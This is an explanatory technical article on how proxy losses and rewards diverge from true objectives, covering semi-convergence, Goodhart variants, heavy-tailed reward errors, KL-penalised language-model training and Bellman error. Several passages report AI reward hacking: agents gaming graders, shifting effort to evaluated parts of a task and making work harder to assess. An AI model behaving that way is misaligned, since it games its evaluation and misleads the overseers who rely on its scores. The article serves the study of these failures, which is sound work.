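# When a proxy loss falls while the true objective gets worse: forms, detection and response in iterative optimisation

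## How a loss can fall while the target gets worse

In iterative optimisation, a computer holds a candidate solution, such as an image, a timetable or the weights of a neural network, and at each step (an iteration) makes a small change to improve a measured number. That number seldom measures exactly what people want. Medical scanner software reduces the mismatch between an image and the X-ray readings, because nobody has the true image to compare it with. Developers train a chatbot to raise a score that predicts which answers people prefer, because nobody can rate every answer. The number and the result usually improve together at first, but if the process runs long enough, the number can keep improving while the result gets no better or gets worse.

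### Terms and signs

The true objective, or target, is what people run the optimisation to achieve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) list reasons why an algorithm often cannot optimise it directly. The target may take too long to compute, be hard to describe formally, or be unknown. The algorithm therefore lowers a proxy loss instead. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the training losses used in machine learning as proxies at best.

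Some fields maximise a reward instead of minimising a loss. A proxy reward is a proxy loss with the sign reversed, so "the loss falls" and "the proxy reward rises" describe the same event. Where an error measures the target, the target gets worse when that error rises.

A penalty is a term that raises the loss for something unwanted, such as a broken constraint or an implausibly jagged image. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (Benning and Burger, 2017) describes the standard form, in which the algorithm minimises the misfit to the data plus α times the penalty, where the number α sets the penalty's weight. People usually add a penalty to bring the proxy closer to the target, but the sum is still a proxy.

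In language-model training, the policy is the model being trained, which writes the answers, and the reference policy is the same model before optimisation began. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on people's comparisons between answers and then use as the proxy reward. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over answers sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability.

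The word "divergence" can mean two things here. Divergence from the target means that the proxy loss keeps improving while the true objective stalls or gets worse. Divergence from the reference is how far the policy has moved from its reference policy, and a policy can move many nats away while the true objective improves throughout.

### Three grades of failure

The proxy reward M can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ is the discrepancy between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model, as do Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Both papers treat optimisation as selection, in which every candidate with M below a threshold is discarded and the threshold is then raised. Gradient descent does not work this way, so their results show what stronger optimisation can do to a target but do not predict a particular run. The results are still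 useful for distinguishing three outcomes that people tend to confuse.

In the mildest case, the proxy and the target both improve while the gap between them widens. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of ξ is a quarter of the variance of G. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, the expected target then rises by about 0.8 for each further point on the threshold, and the rest of the point is error. As the threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among the surviving candidates falls towards zero, but they call the case benign because the target keeps improving. The score increasingly overstates the target, which misleads anyone who reads it as an estimate of quality.

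A target can also stall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a target distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 with an exponentially distributed discrepancy ξ. Once an exponential error exceeds some level, its expected excess over that level is the same however high the level is. Past a certain threshold, all further gains in M therefore come from ξ, and more optimisation neither raises nor lowers the expected target.

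In the worst case, selecting harder on the proxy can lower the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which candidates with a low G tend to have the largest discrepancies, so selecting for a very high M mostly selects for a low G. The expected G then shrinks as a power of the threshold on M. In one setting, with a shape parameter of 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected G to about a quarter.

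The published labels do not match these grades exactly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the target falls to its minimum, and "weak" whenever it stays below its maximum. A target that falls halfway is therefore a strong case under the first definition and a weak case under the second. The plain descriptions (widening gap, stalled target, falling target) avoid this ambiguity.

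Nobody can tell the three cases apart from the loss curve alone, because it shows only the combined change in the target G and the discrepancy ξ. If the proxy reward rises by one point, G may have risen by 0.8 and ξ by 0.2, G may have stayed the same while ξ rose by 1, or G may have fallen by 1 while ξ rose by 2. A smooth, steady descent is good evidence that the algorithm works on the proxy, but it is no evidence about how the gain divides between G and ξ.

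### A worked example

Suppose the unknown is the pair (1, 1), and a measuring device leaves the first number unchanged but shrinks the second to a tenth of its size. Without noise, the reading would be (1, 0.1). Noise adds 0.2 to the second reading, so the data are (1, 0.3).

The proxy loss is half the squared residual, where the residual is the data minus what the device would report for the current estimate. Gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with step size 1. The first part reaches its correct value of 1 after one step and stays there. The second part moves slowly because the device is barely sensitive to it. If its current estimate is x, the device would report 0.1x, so the residual is 0.3 − 0.1x. Each gradient step adds 0.1 times this residual to x, giving 0.99x + 0.03. After k steps, the estimate of the second part is 3(1 − 0.99^k) and its residual is 0.3 × 0.99^k.

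| Step k | Estimate of second part (truth: 1) | Residual of second part | Error of second part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.993 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 2.60 | 0.04 | 1.60 |

The residual shrinks at every step, but the error grows after nearly reaching zero at step 40. From step 110 on, the estimate is worse than the initial guess of zero. In the limit, the residual is zero, the estimate is 3 and the error is 2.

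The algorithm correctly solves the problem it was given, which is to match the reading of 0.3, and the only way to match it is to set the second part to 3. The error has two components. The first is what the algorithm has not yet learned, which would be there even with perfect data. Its size is 0.99^k, which shrinks towards zero. The second is noise that the algorithm has fitted. Its size is 2(1 − 0.99^k), which grows towards 2, the noise of 0.2 divided by the device's sensitivity of 0.1. *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025) gives the same split for this type of iteration in general. Noise is amplified most in the directions where the device is least sensitive, but it also takes the most steps to build up there, which is why stopping early is useful.

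The result at step 40 is near-perfect partly because the two ingredients happen to have opposite signs and cancel. Averaging over many possible noises gives a fairer test. *EarlyStopping* (Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues, 2025), a survey and software package for stopping rules, expresses the expected squared error after m steps as the sum of an approximation error, which usually falls with m, and a noise error, which rises. For random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, that sum for the second part starts at 1, reaches its lowest value of 0.80 around step 22, and then rises towards 4, so on average stopping early helps a little but running to convergence makes the error much worse.

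The same device can produce identical loss curves for a run that reaches the true value and a run that moves away from it. Without noise, the second reading is 0.1, and the estimate climbs steadily to the true value of 1, where the error is 0. With noise of −0.2, the reading is −0.1, and the estimate heads for −1, so the second part gets worse from the first step and its error approaches 2. The loss is the same at every step because in both runs the residual of the second part has size 0.1 × 0.99^k and the first part behaves identically.

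The most common penalty adds half of α times the squared size of the estimate to the loss. With α set to 0.02 and the original data of (1, 0.3), the minimum of the penalised loss is (0.98, 1.00), very close to the true answer, and the algorithm can run to convergence without spoiling it. But only someone who already knew the answer could have chosen 0.02 with confidence. On noise-free data, the same penalty gives 0.33 for the second part instead of 1, as does stopping at step 40. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) treats the penalty and the limited number of steps as two versions of the same filter, which holds back the directions the data barely determine.

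### Semi-convergence

Numerical analysts call this pattern semi-convergence. The iterates approach the true solution for a while and then move away from it, even though the residual keeps shrinking. The standard example is computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs the inside of an object from X-ray measurements at many angles. *Survey of a Class of Iterative Row-Action Methods* (2024) explains that, with noisy data, the iteration moves toward the image that best fits the measurements and only passes near the image people want. According to *GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector* (2021), amplified noise typically outweighs the true image in the fully fitted solution, and the imbalance grows with the size of the problem.

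Cools, Ghysels and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method*, measured this effect on a standard test image of 160 by 160 pixels. They simulated the image's projections from 400 angles, added 1% noise and ran three solvers on the same data. Because they knew the true image, they could compute the real error after each step. It was lowest after 3,000 steps for a classical method called SIRT, after 100 for a faster solver, and after 14 for that solver with the accelerator they had designed. Beyond those points the error rose, which could not be seen from the residual because it tends to keep decreasing with every iteration. When they added a well-chosen penalty on the size of the solution, the error no longer rose after reaching its minimum.

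A number of steps that is safe in one project may not be safe in another. All three solvers used the same image, noise level and proxy, and differed only in how efficiently they optimised. The most efficient solver reached the turning point after 14 steps, and the least efficient after 3,000.

Semi-convergence is common, but it does not occur in every problem. *Flow field tomography with uncertainty quantification using a Bayesian physics-informed neural network* (2021) found it when training a neural network on noisy measurements of a gas flow, regardless of the number of projections. The paper attributes this to conventional methods filling in broad, smooth features before fine detail, which noise corrupts more easily. Most real flows consist largely of broad features, so the early steps bring most of the improvement. One can construct an image that does not consist largely of broad features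 and does not show semi-convergence.

### Where the ideas come from

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi trace the law's usual wording from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In economic policy, the usual explanation is that people change their behaviour in response to the target. The failure in the two-part example needs no such response, because it comes from noise that was in the data before the first step.

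Numerical analysts found the problem separately while working on inverse problems, in which one infers a cause from indirect and noisy measurements. They call the gradient descent in the worked example Landweber iteration, and it dates from 1951. Benning and Burger recount that in the 1970s and 1980s researchers began to study early stopping in its own right, along with rules for when to stop. One such rule, the discrepancy principle, ends the run once the residual falls to the noise level.

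In machine learning, overfitting occurs when the loss on the training set (the proxy) keeps falling while the loss on unseen data (the target) rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count it as an instance of Goodhart's law. The usual remedy is to hold back part of the data as a validation set and stop training when performance on it has worsened often enough. Ziebell and colleagues note that most major software libraries include this method, though it has few theoretical guarantees. Large neural networks can show double descent, in which the loss on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again while the training loss keeps falling. A rise in the loss on unseen data therefore doesn't show whether the run will later recover.

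Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this problem because their main training methods optimise proxies with increasingly capable optimisers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical overview of alignment problems, used the name Goodhart's law for the way optimisation amplifies a misspecified goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had already described a game-playing agent that put collecting reward signals above other measures of success. The current term is reward hacking, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, define as scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way. They cite developers' own reports that recent frontier models still do it. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano,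 who helped invent the training of language models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that this training gives a model an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to Patel's summary of an interview from the same month (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

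## Check how a fixed proxy fails under pressure

A fixed proxy stays the same throughout a run, like a reward model that developers train once and never update. The loss curve does not show how much of a gain is progress on the target and how much comes from the proxy's error, so it is best to consider that error before the run starts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy and its target diverge: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate in the same run.

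### Four mechanisms

The regressional kind comes from noise. The student with the best mark in a large class is probably good at the subject and probably also had a lucky day, so selecting on marks selects for luck as well as ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, since every inexact measure contains some error. Before a run, the important thing to know is how large the error is compared with the real differences between candidates.

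In the extremal kind, optimisation moves the candidates into a region where the relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fitted well only where there was data, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. Sometimes the relation itself changes. For example, an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, even if it works well on ordinary days. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in language models. Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features that previously correlated with quality.

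A proxy can look sound beforehand and still fail this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. As an invented example, suppose the answers' true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward model scores them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. At the start, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.6, because the bad answer with the high score is rare. If training with a KL penalty of weight λ reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

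| Penalty weight λ | Share of the bad answer | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Quality improves slightly at first, because training shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Then the third answer takes over. The correlation on ordinary outputs did not predict this. It is more useful to check the proxy on the kind of output the run will end with, for example by searching for the highest-scoring outputs, however rare, and judging them by hand.

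The causal kind arises when the optimiser acts on the world instead of choosing among existing candidates. Students' marks correlate with their knowledge, but a teacher who alters the marks adds no knowledge. This can happen even when people understand the system perfectly. A developer who knows exactly how wind speed determines a turbine's output can still spoil a site by building so many turbines that they slow the wind. Before a run, it helps to list the ways the optimiser could raise the score and flag those that wouldn't improve the target.

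The adversarial kind involves a second party with goals of its own. In a possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An agent may shift its effort from the unevaluated parts of a task to the evaluated ones, and its developers can respond by evaluating more. The paper also conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent would produce work that is harder to assess, so the same evaluation would cover less of it. Whoever sets up the run should know who gains from a high score and whether that party can influence the measurement.

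### What noise alone can do

The regressional case can be worked out exactly. Suppose the proxy reward is M = G + ξ, as before, and the target G and the error ξ are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Since G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, their expected values given the sum must be equal. If someone picks a candidate with a proxy score of 4, the two expected values add up to 4, so the candidate's expected true value is 2, half its score.

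With unequal variances, the same reasoning leads to the general formula for zero means:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. If the score rises from 4 to 8, the expected true value rises from 2 to 4, even though the gap between them also grows from 2 to 4. Even if the error had 99 times the variance of the true value, each extra point of score would still raise the expected true value by 0.01.

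Part of this conclusion holds without the normal distribution. If the error is independent of the target, a candidate with a higher G is at least as likely to clear any threshold on M as one with a lower G. Selecting the candidates that clear it may therefore raise the average G little or not at all, but cannot lower it below the average of the whole pool.

The fraction in the formula is easy to estimate before a run. Someone measures the target for a random sample of candidates, however much work that takes, and fits a straight line of target against score. The slope shows how much to discount a high score, but only within the range of scores in the sample.

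### Errors with heavy tails

Independent error can still undo earlier gains if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws have heavy tails, unlike the normal distribution.

The weight of the tails affects how two independent quantities reach a large sum. If both are standard normal, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to consist of 5 and 5 as of 0 and 10. If both have a density proportional to (1 + |x|)^−4, 0 and 10 is about 115 times as likely as 5 and 5. With normal distributions, then, a very high score usually means that the target and the error are both high. With heavy tails, nearly all of the score usually comes from one of them, and this is usually the error if the error has the heavier tail.

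El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how selecting by a proxy affects a target that is uniform between 0 and 1 when the proxy's error follows a power law. As selection tightens, the expected target first rises, then drops sharply and ends at the average of the unselected pool. The drop begins when the selected fraction reaches roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target in the whole pool. That fraction is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% without entering the drop requires a correlation of 0.99995.

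When the target also follows a power law, the proxy becomes more and more reliable at the highest scores if the target's tail is heavier than the error's. If the error's tail is heavier, the proxy eventually fails, though perhaps only under very strong selection. In one computed case, the harm appeared only when selection had reached about one candidate in four million.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the same question for language-model training, where developers commonly use a KL penalty to limit the damage from reward-model errors. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such a policy makes an extremely rare, extremely high-scoring kind of answer slightly more likely.

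Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t^−3 under the reference policy. A policy that raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred gains about 15 points of average reward and moves about 0.15 nats from the reference. A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points but moves only about 0.0003 nats. With the lighter tail e^−t, reaching either of these probabilities gains about 10 points and moves the policy about 10 nats, so a large gain in reward requires a large move from the reference.

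Such a policy gives nearly all the same answers as before, so the target's average hardly changes if the target has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model merely ends up no better than it began. The proof shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence without limit, in which case the target may improve too. They think trouble is more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a set value.

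Kwa and colleagues' reassuring results need stronger assumptions. If the target and the error are independent, both have light tails and the target has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty lets the expected target grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they use an example to show how much the result depends on it. The target is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is exactly right about the best candidates.

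Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large errors, because errors of that size are far more common than targets of that size. The expected target levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the mediocre candidates with very high scores are still mostly those with targets near 1.) If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the expected target would have kept rising, so making the proxy more accurate at the top removed the guarantee.

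Dependence between the error and the target can also make the target worse, rather than just cancel the gains from selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but has its thickest tail where the target is worst. Harder selection then drives the expected target towards minus infinity. In the dependent case that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied, a lighter tail on the error makes the target fall faster, contrary to what one would expect from the independent case.

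The available measurements suggest that the tails of reward models are mostly light. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by a chat model, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

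*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise notes that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments use artificially heavy tails. But light tails have not prevented overoptimisation, which other researchers have measured with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence, meaning that the answers with the largest reward errors also tend to be bad.

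Checking the scores for outliers is therefore worthwhile but not enough. The check should also cover whether the answers the proxy overrates most are worse than average. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Where the path turns

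Most of these results treat optimisation as a choice among candidates, while training changes one policy step by step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the target can rise and then fall along such a path, even without noise. In a problem with a finite number of states and actions, each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. It is therefore a linear function of the frequencies for both the proxy reward and the true reward.

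The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. From a point inside, the proxy rises fastest along a straight line, since a linear function increases fastest in the same direction everywhere. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward also rises along this line.

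Eventually the path meets a face and turns to follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward. The path then meets another face and turns again.

In a two-dimensional example, optimising the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. The policy is a point (x, y), with x and y at least 0 and x + y at most 2. The proxy is x and the true reward is x + 2y. Starting from (0.5, 1), the policy moves to (1, 1) as x increases, and the true reward rises from 2.5 to 3. It is then on the boundary x + y = 2, where each further increase in x reduces y by the same amount. When the policy reaches (2, 0), the true reward has fallen to 2, below its starting value.

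If the true reward were x + y/2 instead, it would rise throughout the same path, from 1 to 2. The direction of x + 2y is 63 degrees from the proxy's, and that of x + y/2 is 27 degrees. Along this edge, the true reward falls as the proxy rises if the angle between their directions exceeds 45 degrees.

The picture explains why a closer proxy is safer and why more pressure is riskier. As the path turns, its angle with the proxy's own direction keeps widening, so the path becomes more likely to run against the true reward. Practical algorithms follow this steepest path only roughly. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule from the geometry.

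To estimate how common the effect is, the researchers generated many small problems: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They optimised each proxy at a range of pressures and checked whether the true reward rose and then declined. This happened in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

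This 2024 result comes from small environments and counts any drop, however slight. The effect occurred in about one case in five, but that rate doesn't predict how often real runs will fail, because the proxies were random blends, whereas real reward models are trained on data and real loss functions are chosen by engineers. The result does show that the effect can occur without noise, heavy tails or an adversary. The geometry is a reason to ask, for a real run, which constraints the optimiser will meet first and what it will trade away there.

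Training can go wrong along the way even when the proxy ranks the best answer highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect under policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust a policy in small steps towards higher reward. Suppose a reward model gives a bad answer a mediocre score that is still above the policy's current average. If the policy produces that answer more often than the best one, training can make the bad answer more frequent and stall there for a while. As the title suggests, other errors can help training, so the number of mistakes a reward model makes is a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

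### Features the proxy leaves out

Many proxies accurately measure some of what matters but omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources make some combinations impossible. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts, which would raise the proxy further, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

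Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality brings those two to about 7.1 each. If no attribute can go below zero, the other two end up at zero, and utility is about 14.1.

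Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on the starting point, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm. They require that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region (a compact set). Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this condition. When it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

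In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that optimising an incomplete proxy tends to end badly but rejects this condition as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm in a given case. Suppose happiness x and beauty y cannot fall below 0, 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and utility is x + y. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if we start at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if we start at (2, 2), because the lower limit on beauty prevents a net loss. The condition holds in both cases. It is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

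Neth suggests two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. A run to convergence then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the starting state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. A run to convergence then ends in a worse state than it started in.

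To use Actual Balance as a check, a team can list what the proxy leaves out and ask, for each item, whether any achievable gain elsewhere would make up for losing it entirely. If the answer is no for any item that competes with the proxy for resources, the team should not run that proxy to convergence. The conditions can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins, and Neth accepts that optimising a proxy often helps in the short run.

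### Is divergence the normal case?

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed proxy usually becomes harmful under optimisation. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a harmful proxy exists with the claim that a typical proxy is harmful.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a strong version of the first claim. In a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation leads to the worst state. One example is a railway junction with four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The setting worth 0 makes two trains collide. A proxy that values the other three correctly but rates the collision at 1 will produce a collision if the optimiser is strong enough.

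However, many single mistakes would do no harm. If the proxy rated the collision at 0.8, the best setting would still have the highest score. Cross and colleagues show that a small error rate does not rule out disaster, but they do not estimate how often disaster follows. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues, cited by Karwowski and colleagues, showed that no non-trivial proxy in reinforcement learning comes with a guarantee against reward hacking, but not how often reward hacking occurs.

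*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, argues that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse than not optimising at all. Adding independent noise to the proxy does not produce such a model, for the reason given in the threshold argument above. Leaving part of the true objective out of the proxy may not produce one either. The post's example is a Soviet nail factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. If the factory starts with a random mould, its nails are as likely to be too big as too small. When they are too big, a smaller mould makes the nails both more numerous and more useful.

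According to the post, harm becomes likely once the easy improvements have run out and more of one good thing means less of another, a state economists call Pareto-optimal. The post predicts that most real systems start near this state, because people quickly agree on changes that have no downside and then argue about the rest. Even then, pushing a nail factory to make more nails may help for a while if it has been putting too much effort into perfecting each one.

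A comment under the post gives a geometric example in which x² + y² is at most 2, the target is x + y, and the proxy is x. Inside this disc, raising x raises the target. At the edge, raising x means lowering y, and the run ends with a target of 1.41 when 2 was possible. Karwowski and colleagues' path turns because it has reached a similar limit, beyond which the proxy can rise only if something else falls.

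In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that this will change as AI systems become more capable. They compare random behaviour with the skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

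They give conditions under which a highly capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a fixed proxy for outcomes. One condition is a large gap between these two outcomes. To avoid the catastrophe, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also avoids it and still produces valuable results.

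These positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If the error is independent of the target, selecting on the proxy cannot push the expected target below its starting level, and if the error's tail is also light enough, the target keeps improving. The pessimistic results assume that either the largest errors fall on bad outcomes or the omitted features compete with the proxy for the same resources. They also assume that the optimiser is strong enough to reach those outcomes or use up those resources.

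How far the system starts from its limits also matters. A crude first version can usually improve in many ways at once, so almost any sensible proxy will help it. The same proxy may begin to do harm within a few steps if people have already tuned the system for years, because few improvements are left that don't make something else worse.

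## Check whether errors can cancel inside the loss

A proxy can also fail because of how the loss is constructed, even if it leaves nothing out and the data contain no noise. Some losses measure the difference between two quantities that the optimiser controls. If both go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small, just as two clocks set by each other can agree while both are an hour slow.

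For any loss in which errors can cancel, it helps to ask which quantity it subtracts from which, which error cancels, and what bound on the target remains. The answers differ between value estimates in reinforcement learning, preference training for language models, and neural networks that solve physical equations.

### Bellman error

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in each state it reaches and collects rewards. A value function gives the total reward to expect if the agent takes a certain action in a certain state and then follows a given policy. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount γ, often 0.99.

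The true values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value now equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value at the next step. People usually can't compute the true values, but they can check how well an estimate Q satisfies the equation. The amount by which it fails is the Bellman error:

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what may happen next. The Bellman error is the proxy, and the target is the value error Δ, the estimate Q minus the true value.

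For the true values, the right-hand side is zero. Subtracting that zero from the equation above removes the reward and leaves:

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted value error at the next step. If every estimate is 100 too high and the discount is 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. These estimates also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although their value errors are a hundred times smaller.

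A bound remains because the discount leaves 1% of a constant error uncancelled. If the average absolute Bellman error is C, the average absolute value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.99 and a Bellman error of 1, that is a range from about 0.5 to 100. The low end occurs when the value error changes sign at every step, so that the two terms add up instead of cancelling. The averages must weight states and actions by how often the policy visits them in the long run. (Fujimoto and colleagues use discounted visits instead, for which the upper limit can fail.)

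Even this bound disappears if the data are incomplete. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain only one step, from state A to state B. An estimate of 99 for A and 100 for B has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on that step. Both values are badly wrong, but the data don't show what happens after B, so for any estimate of A, the optimiser can choose a value for B that makes the error zero.

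Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They took an expert policy for each robot and estimated its values with three methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the current and the next estimate together to shrink the Bellman error.
- Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the current estimate and holds the next one fixed for a while, which amounts to repeated fitting to the model's own value estimates.
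- Monte Carlo estimation ignores the Bellman equation and fits the rewards that the agent went on to collect.

With a million steps of the expert's own behaviour as data, Bellman residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error.

The mismatch grew when the researchers added noise to the behaviour that produced the data, so that the data lacked many of the steps the expert would take. These are the results for the humanoid robot, with the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a fraction of the average true value:

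| Noise level | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

From the first row to the last, residual minimisation's Bellman error falls to a sixteenth, while its value error grows tenfold. In every row, fitted Q-evaluation has a far larger Bellman error but is more accurate.

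Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error within a single method, on data from the policy itself. They suggest that a single method's estimates tend to be biased in similar ways. A falling Bellman error on such data can therefore indicate progress within a run, but it is a poor way to choose between methods.

This is still the accepted view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the result as a reason not to measure accuracy by the Bellman error. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) has the same limit when it uses a second model to predict the errors of a value function. That model estimates the value error if it learns from complete observed returns, but if it learns from one-step differences, it estimates the Bellman error and the factor 1/(1 − γ) reappears in the bound.

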